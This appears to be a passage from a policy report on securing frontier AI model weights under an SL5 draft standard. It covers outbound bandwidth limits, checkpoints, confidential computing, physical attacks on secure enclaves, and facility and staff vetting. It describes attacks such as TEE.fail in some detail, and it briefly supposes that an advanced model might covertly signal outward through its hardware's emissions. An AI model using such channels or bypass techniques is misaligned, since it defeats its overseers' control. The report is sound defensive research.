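The scheme assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that cross the boundary. If they aren't, the draft requires other controls. Text easily meets the condition. At roughly four bytes per token, a 1 Mbit/s connection can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day, enough for a great deal of internal research. Images, video and detailed recordings of a model's internal activity are far larger. The assumption also fails for small models. A hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters, compressed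 to four bits per parameter, could be copied out over a 10 Mbit/s connection in about 2.2 hours. Clusters that serve the public send out much more data than internal ones and would need looser limits.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep legitimate traffic small. Systems that need large amounts of data can move inside the enclave, and the enclave can summarise results before releasing them. It can also remove a model's "thinking" tokens, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. A covered model could even send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, leaving a less capable model outside to write the code. Each of these measures has a drawback. For example, if only final answers are released, researchers and security staff lose evidence about how the model reached them.

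The draft lists the value of the limit as an open question. A contract could instead set a minimum time for stealing the weights and let each operator calculate its own limit. If the minimum were one year for the hypothetical model at four bits, the limit would be about 250 kilobits per second. The calculation should cover every enclave that holds the same model, because ten enclaves with separate 1 Mbit/s limits could together release data at 10 Mbit/s. It would also have to include any other way out, such as a maintenance connection. The SP 800-53 control behind this part of the draft already calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which the operator tries to smuggle data out. An inspector could watch one and measure how fast harmless test data leaves.

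### Checkpoints as copies of the model

The limit does not protect copies of the weights stored outside the enclave. The most likely such copy is a checkpoint, which the Foundation for American Innovation calls "a portable copy of the model". The SL5 draft has no separate control for checkpoints. Its rules for covered models should apply to them, but an operator might treat checkpoint storage as ordinary backup equipment unless a contract names checkpoints.

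The outbound limit effectively requires checkpoints to be stored inside the enclave. At 10 Mbit/s, sending one checkpoint of the hypothetical model to outside storage would take more than two weeks, and operators save new ones far more often than that. The checkpoint storage has to follow the same rule about signed code, and it should be separate from the storage that exchanges datasets with outside systems. A developer that wants a backup elsewhere in case of fire can send an encrypted drive to another enclave.

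Very few people need to read a checkpoint file. The training program writes it, and the recovery program reads it after a failure. Evaluation and interpretability programs may need a particular version, but they can run inside the enclave and release only their results. A sensible rule would give these programs narrow permissions and give human accounts none by default. The training program should be able to add checkpoints but not alter old ones, so an intruder who takes it over can't corrupt the copies needed for recovery. The system can also sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature before loading, which would expose later tampering. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping a history of who used each model and version, partly to spot unusual activity.

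Moving a checkpoint should require two people. The draft requires dual authorisation for sensitive operations on covered models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels. The system must enforce dual authorisation technically, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can decrypt the file alone. This prevents one dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, from taking a copy. Two people could still collude, and SP 800-53 suggests rotating the duty to make that harder.

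Requiring two-person approval for routine recovery would leave a cluster idle much of the time, because hardware fails so often. People who approve dozens of identical requests a day also stop reading them. The rule would work better if it covered copying a checkpoint to a drive, changing who can read it and releasing its keys, and left reloads inside the enclave automatic. Unlike the air gap, these protections would suit almost any training cluster, so a standard below SL5 could adopt them with few changes.

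### Training across several sites

The main objection to the enclave design is that the largest training runs no longer fit in one building. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes training across data centres as increasingly common. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's systems, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. About 11% of the traffic in Meta's 100,000-GPU set-up crosses between buildings, including both the model's parameters and the adjustments to them. Li and colleagues expect limits on power supply to push future runs into regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

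Guo and Tomlinson use Microsoft as their example. The company links its sites by dedicated fibre so that they can work on the same training run almost in real time. Microsoft explains that large jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Its linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

Ordinary multi-site training can't work under an outbound limit, because the limit slows training traffic as much as it slows theft. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains that sites usually combine their adjustments to the weights after every batch of data. Each exchange sends about as much data between neighbouring sites as the model itself contains. At 10 Mbit/s, one exchange for the hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 18.5 days, and a run needs a vast number of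 them. For a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, Epoch AI calculated that neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, which could carry 2 terabytes in less than three milliseconds. It estimated that this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so cost alone is unlikely to keep developers at one site.

A fast link between two enclaves doesn't by itself connect them to the outside world, but its cable runs through places the developer doesn't guard. Attackers there could intercept the traffic or, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, insert themselves between the sites and tamper with a training run. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption, even with several encryptors in series, would hold off the most capable states. They list this among their main open questions and ask for evidence that might change the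 requirement to use physical media. They acknowledge that if such links can't be made safe, this requirement could rule out training across distant sites altogether.

Their workaround, which they call speculative, is to split reinforcement learning between sites and carry the adjustments between them on drives once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to improve its scores. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which many sites can do separately. Drives could carry enough data, since 2 terabytes fits on one drive and a daily delivery would move as much as a 185 Mbit/s connection. The difficulty is that the sites would train for a whole day without exchanging adjustments.

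Researchers have shown that sites can exchange adjustments much less often than usual, but still far more often than once a day. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which groups of accelerators at distant sites trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as groups in one place, while the usual method ran more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper's simulations exchanged adjustments every 24 training steps, whereas a daily drive would arrive every 1,440 steps if each step took one minute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the test used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Those speeds are slow for training but 200 to 500 times the 10 Mbit/s limit.

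Reinforcement learning may offer a better route, because each step changes few of the weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% to 3% of parameters changed per step in the models it measured. Sending just the changes cut the data per step by a factor of 79 for an 8-billion-parameter model. If that ratio held for the hypothetical 2-terabyte model, one update would be about 25 gigabytes and would cross a 10 Mbit/s boundary in 5.6 hours. That allows about four updates a day, so a run of 800 steps would take roughly six months. The attempts sent back to the training site are small enough to cause no trouble. Sites could keep working with old weights between updates, but *AuroraRL* argues that a lag of several steps harms the model's quality. The draft's workaround would therefore need a training method that tolerates much longer delays than these experiments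 did.

It is unclear how much the single-facility rule would hurt in practice. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to spread a run across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Microsoft describes each of its new sites as a single network that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and an enclave at such a site could still train a very large model. But the largest available site would limit the size of a run, putting a company that accepted the rule at a disadvantage against a rival that didn't.

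A standard could ease the conflict by defining "facility" carefully. The draft already requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including encrypted traffic between buildings. Such conduits are practical between neighbouring buildings on one campus. An enclave covering the whole campus would permit the kind of run Meta described if the buildings were close enough. Nobody could guard 700 miles of cable the same way. For protection below SL5, a standard could reasonably allow long-distance links with two independent encryptors, as long as it treated the connected sites as one enclave with a single outbound limit.

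### What researchers lose

The ban on interactive coding inside enclaves would affect even a developer with a single site. Researchers often work by running a few lines of code on a model, looking at the result and changing the next few lines. Under the draft, they would have to finish a program, test it and get it signed before it could access a covered model. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much this would slow research, which would depend mostly on how long approval took. If approval took an hour, someone who now tries a new idea every few minutes might manage eight in a working day.

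The ban would matter less for early work. Developers can run models they consider lower risk on the rest of the SL5 Network, which allows quick experiments with code that hasn't passed full review. Researchers could develop a method on a smaller model and take only the finished program into the enclave. However, some questions arise only in the largest model, including many that matter for understanding how it behaves. Faults in a training run are also hard to reproduce elsewhere. If a run cost $2 million a day, a four-hour wait to approve a repair would waste about $330,000.

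Banning interactive sessions would keep anyone from improvising with direct access to the weights. An interactive session lets its user run almost anything, so an attacker who hijacked one could search the enclave for other copies, interfere with monitoring or alter a checkpoint. The outbound limit would still slow the theft of the whole model, but it does nothing to prevent sabotage and little to protect small secrets, such as a training method that fits in a few pages. Against the attackers that SL5 assumes, the ban's benefits seem to outweigh its drawbacks.

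For a less demanding standard, a partial ban might be enough. A developer could sign a set of flexible analysis tools and let researchers change the settings freely, so that most everyday questions needed no new approval. The settings would need strict limits, because a tool that accepts arbitrary instructions is effectively an interactive session. Automated review could also shorten the wait for new code, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may craft code to deceive AI reviewers. Nobody has yet published a measurement of the delay, but a trial with a working research team could provide one before a contract imposed either version of the ban.

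## Securing accelerators, firmware and management systems

The outbound limit slows a thief who has already reached the weights, but keeping the thief from reading them depends on the machines inside the enclave. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator can't compute on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so it has to decrypt them before running the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how attackers could steal models from serving clusters, points out that the weights then stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs, and that the chip reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. An attacker who can observe that memory has plenty of time to copy them.

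### From storage to the chip and back

When a server loads encrypted model weights, its main processor (CPU) normally decrypts them into main memory and sends them to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a computer. Accelerators that share a model then exchange data over faster links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Anyone who administers the server can read the decrypted weights in main memory and can usually read the accelerator's memory too.

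Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data unreadable to the host machine and its operator while a program uses it. NVIDIA publishes few details of its version, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by monitoring an H100, a widely used accelerator. The weights travel as follows:

1. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's operator never holds. The developer's software runs inside it.
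2. That software and the accelerator agree on session keys for the traffic between them.
3. The software asks the accelerator for an attestation report, which is signed proof of the chip's identity and firmware. It checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and the firmware measurements against NVIDIA's published values.
4. If the checks pass, the software encrypts the block of weights with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
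5. The accelerator copies the block, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a firewall hides from the host.
6. Anything that leaves the region, such as an answer or a checkpoint, goes back through the buffer in encrypted form.

| Where the weights are | Who can read them on an ordinary server | Who can read them with confidential computing |
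|---|---|---|
| Storage, in encrypted form | Anyone with the decryption key | Anyone with the decryption key |
| Server's main memory | Host operator, cloud administrator, someone tapping the memory slots | Possibly someone tapping the memory slots |
| Connection to the accelerator | Host operator, cloud administrator, someone tapping the connection | None of these |
| Accelerator's memory | Host operator, cloud administrator, someone able to open and probe the chip | Someone able to open and probe the chip |
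| Links between accelerators | Someone tapping the link | None of these on recent products, but someone tapping the link on some older ones |

The protections on the H100 mostly held when Gu and colleagues tested them. The researchers tried to read the accelerator's control registers as a hostile administrator might. About 8% of the fields returned a value in normal mode, but only 0.02% did in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 fields do. The host could still see some details of the commands passing through the buffer, but not their contents. The researchers couldn't assess transfers by CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use, because much of it is closed-source.

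### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect model weights even if an attacker takes over the server around it, taps its cables or attacks the chip itself. Their draft has six main requirements, which NVIDIA's products meet to varying degrees.

| Requirement | What NVIDIA's products offer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust: a built-in identity key and key store that the host can't read | An identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture | Small |
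| Attestation to a remote party, without trusting the host | Signed reports on the accelerator's firmware and configuration | Attackers have passed the check with a report from another machine |
| Memory that the host can't read, under the accelerator's own control | A protected region behind a firewall | On Blackwell, the isolation depends on the CPU's protections |
| Encrypted links between chips | Encryption among up to 8 accelerators on Blackwell and 72 on Rubin | Traffic between racks needs separate protection |
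| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Dense packaging that makes probing difficult | Vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop |
| Execution of authorised code only | Firmware that NVIDIA has signed | On Blackwell, checks on other code depend on the CPU, and nothing stops harmful combinations of approved code |

Encryption between chips has improved quickly. An older mode for linking eight H100 or H200 accelerators removes NVLink encryption to gain speed. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink in its eight-accelerator B200 and B300 systems. The latest product, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera CPUs, which NVIDIA says is in full production. According to StorageReview (2026), its protection covers the CPUs, the accelerators and the whole NVLink network, and every connection is encrypted. Rubin therefore comes much closer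 to the draft's requirement for encrypted links, although this protection is for one rack and a large training cluster contains many.

The dependence on the CPU is harder to remove. The confidential virtual machine has the privileges to configure the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into it also undermines the accelerator's protections. Rubin's protected group still includes its CPUs, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that can block the host's access on its own. They also want data to stay encrypted from its origin until the accelerator has blocked the host from the relevant memory.

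### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Two attacks published in 2025 showed the risk of relying on the CPU. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) traces both attacks to the deterministic memory encryption in current server CPUs, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. In TEE.fail, the interposer records encrypted memory traffic, and the attacker matches it against the ciphertexts of known values to work out a secret. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to one physical location to extract secrets.

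In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign fake reports for any machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer. The attack broke the CPU protections that NVIDIA's attestation relied on, not NVIDIA's chip.

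The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system's core. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time at about three minutes. RAND's amateur attackers could afford the equipment, but few of them could get near a server in a guarded data centre. A technician working there could, and so could a state that had recruited one. Confidential computing therefore protects a developer that rents its cluster much better against the cloud company's remote administrators than against its on-site staff.

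CPU makers don't plan to fix the weakness in current products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation because the company considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope, but some of its recent Xeon processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update couldn't change the memory encryption. An older Intel design for consumer processors resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Servers also need to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in the older design.

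*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that needs no physical access and extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A standard should therefore list the processor models it accepts and remove a model when researchers break its security.

Checking where a chip is, as well as what it is running, is a partial remedy. In Sakurai's system, the organisation that runs a data centre issues a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier. A developer's key server could refuse to release the decryption key to any CPU without a certificate. The check adds about five milliseconds and defeats an attacker who performs TEE.fail on a machine at home. It can't detect an interposer that an insider installs in a machine whose CPU has a certificate, so the operator still has to physically guard the servers.

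### The cost in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of these protections by running the same workloads on a server with eight B200 accelerators, with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai and have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published the unfavourable results.

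| Workload | Slowdown with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Inference on one accelerator, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Inference on one accelerator, patched software | Usually under 1% |
| Inference on four or eight accelerators, long answers | About 1.5% on four and 3% on eight |
| Inference on eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |

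The slowdown has two main causes. First, each command from the CPU to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a program may send around 180 commands to produce one step of output. In a synthetic test, recording those commands as a single bundle cut the total time from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. Second, encrypting NVLink reduces data transfer speed between accelerators by 10% to 18%, which software tuning can't recover. Training slows down more than inference because its accelerators exchange more data. NVIDIA reports that confidential inference reaches up to 98% of normal speed, which fits the best results here.

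If the training figure held, a 100-day, $200 million run would take another 10 to 13 days and cost another $20 million to $26 million. The penalty could be larger in practice, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. On Blackwell, confidential computing blocks the direct transfers between network cards and accelerator memory that large training runs depend on, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPU. A new industry standard called TDISP should restore direct transfers once the accelerators, network cards and drivers all support it.

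Confidential computing also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, since those tools could reveal protected data. But for inference, the measured overhead is low enough for a standard to require confidential computing now. For large-scale training on Blackwell, I think a standard should first require a test on a multi-server cluster and rely on the enclave's other defences in the meantime.

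### Approved operations that leak weights together

Restricting an accelerator to signed code doesn't fully protect the weights, because an attacker may be able to misuse approved programs. A model runs as a long series of small programs that multiply, add or copy blocks of memory, and the host normally decides which one runs next. An attacker who controls the host could use an approved program that copies data within the chip to copy the weights instead of an answer, then export the copy with another approved program that sends out results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. Gu and colleagues found a related weakness in the H100. A hostile host could reorder, repeat or skip some commands by altering the unencrypted details around them.

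One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to check that programs run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also doesn't require the owner of the weights to trust the CPU. Only a chipmaker could add such a check to a commercial accelerator's firmware.

The other remedy is for the developer to merge the small programs into larger ones, called fused kernels, and verify that they can't release protected data either alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chipmaker, but it adds engineering work for the developer. It suits inference best, since the same sequence runs for every request. Research on a model's internal workings changes constantly, so every new experiment might need a new kernel and another round of verification. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both remedies for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research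 as an open question. Until someone answers it, the outbound limit has to contain any successful composition attack.

### The systems that control the machines

An attacker could also target the management plane. The baseboard management controller on each server can restart it and update its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson note that the controller can also change the start-up settings and control how the server boots, so an intruder could make the server start the intruder's software instead of the developer's. Job schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes are another target because they assign programs to machines. Someone who controlled one could place a malicious program on a server that holds weights.

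Reinstalling the operating system does not remove a firmware implant, because it rewrites only a disk, not the memory chip that holds the server's start-up code. When the server restarts, the implant runs before the operating system, with higher privileges, and can tamper with the new copy as it loads. Network cards, storage controllers and accelerators have their own firmware, so cleaning one component may leave another infected. Removing an intruder from a cluster could mean checking several chips on each of thousands of servers.

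A hardware root of trust makes such implants harder to install by checking the firmware's signature before the firmware runs. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even when an attacker fully controls the host. For other components, it leaves start-up checks to existing government rules. Version 0.1 has no control specifically for management controllers, so a contract based on the draft would need to add one.

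Confidential computing limits what an intruder in the management plane can steal. NVIDIA designed its version on the assumption that attackers may control the management controller. The accelerator's confidential mode turns off only after a reset, and the accelerator can wipe its memory and delete its session keys before the host regains access. If the intruder restarted the server without protection, the server should fail attestation, and the key server could then withhold the weights. The intruder could still shut the cluster down, which confidential computing isn't designed to prevent. If a cluster trains without confidential computing to save time, an intruder who took over the management plane could probably read the weights directly.

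Rules for data left in accelerator memory should similarly depend on whether the accelerator is in confidential mode. In that mode, the H100 can erase memory that a program has finished using, and it checks the signatures on the erase commands. Otherwise, the operator has to make sure the memory is cleared between jobs. Clearing it matters even when one company owns the whole cluster, because a researcher's job could follow one that used weights the researcher isn't allowed to see. An inspector could test the rule by running a job that fills the memory with a known pattern, then a second job under another account that searches for it.

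The Foundation for American Innovation would treat the management network as Tier 0. I think that calls for stricter rules than for any other system except the weight storage itself:

- Administrators should reach the management network only from dedicated workstations, with no route from researchers' machines or the internet.
- Each management controller should have its own credentials, so that a leaked password opens one server.
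- Firmware updates and changes to boot settings should need two people's approval, and the operator should try them on a few servers first.
- A weight enclave's management network should lie inside the enclave. Otherwise, it could give a thief a way around the outbound limit.

These rules would slow repairs in clusters where hardware fails every day. Letting software handle ordinary restarts would avoid most of the delay, because a restart with approved firmware and settings is of little use to an attacker.

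### Dependence on a few chipmakers

A developer can impose those rules itself, but it can't add tamper protection or a new kind of memory encryption to a chip it buys. Developers that design their own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs, have more control. Most others have to persuade a supplier to add these features, and they have little leverage because there are so few chipmakers.

They also have to do it before a chip's design is final. Thiergart and colleagues would write the required security features into purchase contracts as functional requirements. Buyers would then test a sample of accelerators on delivery to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available by their target date of 2028 or 2029. Chips for those clusters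 are probably already in design.

Chipmakers currently have limited reason to provide all the protection called for in the draft. They sell confidential computing mainly to customers who worry about their cloud provider's software and administrators, and AMD's and Intel's responses to TEE.fail suggest they expect data centres to handle physical security. Protecting chips against a state that can open them would take engineering effort and might make them slower, to serve a small group of buyers.

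A standard could address this by separating what operators can do now from what they should require in later purchases. Signed firmware, attestation, encrypted links within a server and memory clearing are available today. Accelerators that isolate their own memory without the CPU, memory encryption that varies with every write, and checks on the order of operations could have a later deadline that applies only to new chips. Until then, operators would have to compensate with guarded rooms and strict limits on physical access to the servers. Chipmakers would be more likely to meet the deadline if several large buyers adopted the same list, since a supplier can easily refuse a request from one customer.

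## Securing buildings, staff and suppliers

Until chipmakers sell accelerators that withstand physical attack, an operator has to rely on its building and staff to protect the machines. It also has to trust its suppliers, because a tampered part can arrive in an ordinary delivery. Guo and Tomlinson do not cover these subjects, so the SL5 draft has the most detailed rules for them.

### Rooms built to keep secrets

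The model for those rules is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive in May 2010 under the title *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*.

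Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 to AI by replacing classified information with covered models and other secrets, and government clearances with the top level of a company's own vetting system. The company's security chief or site manager approves the building, where a government official would approve a SCIF. Which parts of the directive apply depends on whether the operator fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the loss of research secrets. Soundproof walls, for instance, do little to protect a weight file, but they help keep researchers' discussions of training methods secret.

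The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every system with a network path to protected information is in a Red Zone, including the workstations in a research office. Systems in a Black Zone have no such path, though they may be in the same building. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and pipes, cables and air ducts must pass through it without leaving gaps. The draft forbids windows unless safety codes require them. People enter and leave through vestibules with two interlocking doors, where sensors detect anyone slipping in behind an employee. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside Red Zones.

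The construction must also stop electromagnetic leaks through radio signals and small fluctuations on power lines. The government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. The draft requires radio shielding in the structure and dedicated equipment that hides the fluctuations. Machines that process covered models also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with the outside.

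Alarm sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff lock them in approved containers whenever they leave. Staff can't lock away the weights on a running cluster, so the 5-minute limit seems the right one. But the government's building rules, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, allow up to 15 minutes if the site has outer layers of security, such as a fence with a controlled gate.

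That concession would be risky for an AI cluster. Schneier on Security reported that the memory-tapping attack on server CPUs takes about three minutes, so an intruder who already controlled a server's software might finish before the guards arrived. The outer fence and doors should therefore set off the alarm long before anyone reaches a rack.

### Cost and construction time

Shielding is hard to add later because it is part of the walls, ceilings and doors. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told the owners of all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705's requirements by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that many existing rooms, and possibly most, would need a complete rebuild to meet the new shielding rules. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo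 of 4 May 2026 withdrew the planning process behind the 2028 timeline. Version 1.5.1 of the ICD 705 technical specification, from 2021, remains in force, but stricter rules are still likely. A contract should therefore name the version it requires, so that a developer doesn't build to one version and then face inspection under another.

The specification advises builders to agree security plans with the approving official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. It also warns that prefabricated rooms sold as "built to SCIF standards" may not meet those standards, so a developer that buys prefabricated data centre modules shouldn't accept such a label as proof. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), everyone who works on a SCIF must be a US citizen, some roles require higher clearances, and security staff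 oversee the work throughout. These rules reduce the number of available contractors.

Plante Moran estimates that larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. At $500, a hypothetical data hall of 200,000 square feet would cost $100 million, far less than the accelerators inside it, which would probably cost billions. But these prices come mostly from offices and meeting rooms, and a data hall could cost considerably more because it has far more cooling pipes and power cables running through its shielded walls.

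Critics already think SCIFs cost too much. An article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, blames "valueless and exponential cost growth" on officials who apply countermeasures without assessing the risk at each site. It argues that a checklist approach is as likely to underprotect one building as to overprotect another. This is a good reason to settle the rack question by measuring how much signal escapes from a real shielded hall.

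Published schedules vary widely. In its marketing, Bryan Construction, which builds SCIFs, claims 4 to 6 months for planning approval, design and construction if the client involves it early, and contrasts this with a process of 18 to 24 months. Large data centres often take one to two years to build, but xAI, which saved time by using an existing factory, said it had its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days. A developer that wanted a Red Zone in such a building would have to build a shielded enclosure inside it.

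Even in the builder's best case, building the shielded hall would take most or all of the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for the switch to SL5, so the hall has to be built before the switch begins.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that a highly secure site can be built today with proven technology if it only runs finished models. The two judgements are compatible because the RAND design accepts fixed software, limited connections and tightly restricted entry, which would make research very difficult.

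More specific construction rules may follow. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 draft, presented "AI705", an overlay that adapts ICD 705 to AI data centres, at a July 2026 workshop (agenda in NIST, 2026).

### Power and cooling

Attackers can also stop a cluster by interfering with the equipment that powers and cools it. Accelerators turn almost all their electricity into heat, and they slow down or shut off within minutes if cooling fails. Someone who took over the cooling controllers could halt a training run without touching a server, much as attackers interfered with the French supermarkets' refrigerators. Small, repeated disturbances might do more damage, because engineers would probably mistake their effects for everyday hardware failures.

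The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI data centres could also disrupt connected infrastructure. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs listed insecure facility management systems among the top ten risks to AI data centres.

Existing documents give operators little help with this. The SL5 draft's rules on power are meant to prevent leaks, and Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. A standard could start with a few requirements:

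- Building controls should have their own network, with no connection to the cluster's management plane.
- Suppliers should get remote access only for a specific repair, or not at all.
- Temperature cut-offs should work locally, even if an attacker controls the central system.
- Staff should practise running the cooling by hand.

### Vetting and watching staff

Guards and walls don't stop an employee with a valid badge, so the SL5 draft assigns every job a sensitivity level based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. The five levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the model weights.

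| Level | What the employee agrees to | Screening and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; SenL-1 staff rescreened every 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | More monitoring than the levels below |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval | Adds interviews with the employee and referees |
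| SenL-5 | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving | Interviews, intensive monitoring on the most sensitive systems, rescreening every 13 months |

The company's insider threat team includes security, legal and personnel staff and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. SP 800-53 says that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues, and that using personnel records to look for such trouble raises serious privacy concerns. The industry already accepts the basic idea, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends programmes to detect insider threats.

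Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Keeping one pair on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A large cluster where machines fail every day would need many pairs.

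The rule is more awkward for researchers. Any workstation that can reach protected information must be in a Red Zone, so a researcher who uses one needs either SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort. A vetting level designed for a few custodians could then apply to much of the research staff. A June 2026 update of the draft may narrow the problem. The updated control, *Personnel Screening* (SL5 Task Force, 2026), links vetting to unescorted access to weight enclaves, where far fewer people need to be. Contracts should link vetting to the same kind of access.

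### Whether a private employer can vet against a state

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is enough. Employees fill in a form modelled on the government's SF-86 questionnaire, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's undisclosed contacts. The government also uses continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information about most people in federal positions, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The updated draft therefore lets companies either use their own sensitivity levels or formally partner with government investigators, though a partnership may require new legal authority.

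Screening is weakest against the attackers SL5 is designed to stop. A state can spend years preparing a candidate with a clean record, or bribe or threaten someone who was honest when hired. If a company has 500 people at SenL-5 and each has a 0.2% chance of working for a foreign state, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Better vetting lowers that figure but can't bring it close to zero.

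The two-person rule helps more because it forces the state to recruit both members of a pair. If two of the 500 were spies and the company paired people at random, the chance that a given pair was made up of both spies would be about 1 in 125,000. The company should therefore assign the pairs itself, since two spies who could pick their own shifts would work together.

Stricter vetting also creates legal and hiring difficulties. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether companies can do the monitoring in states with strong privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which are common ways to check identity at a secure door. California, where the draft places its example of a remote office, in San Francisco, regulates background investigations and gives employees rights over the data their employers hold.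 It also voids most noncompete agreements, so some restrictions on departing custodians might not hold up in court.

Foreign staff are also difficult to screen, and Thiergart and colleagues have no settled way to give non-US citizens and overseas offices equivalent screening. A company that excluded foreign citizens would lose many potential researchers, and blanket exclusions could break laws against employment discrimination. Nevo suggests that screening might need exemptions from employment law and cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which require nuclear plant operators to screen workers before giving them unescorted access. A developer acting alone would face these problems while its rivals hired more freely.

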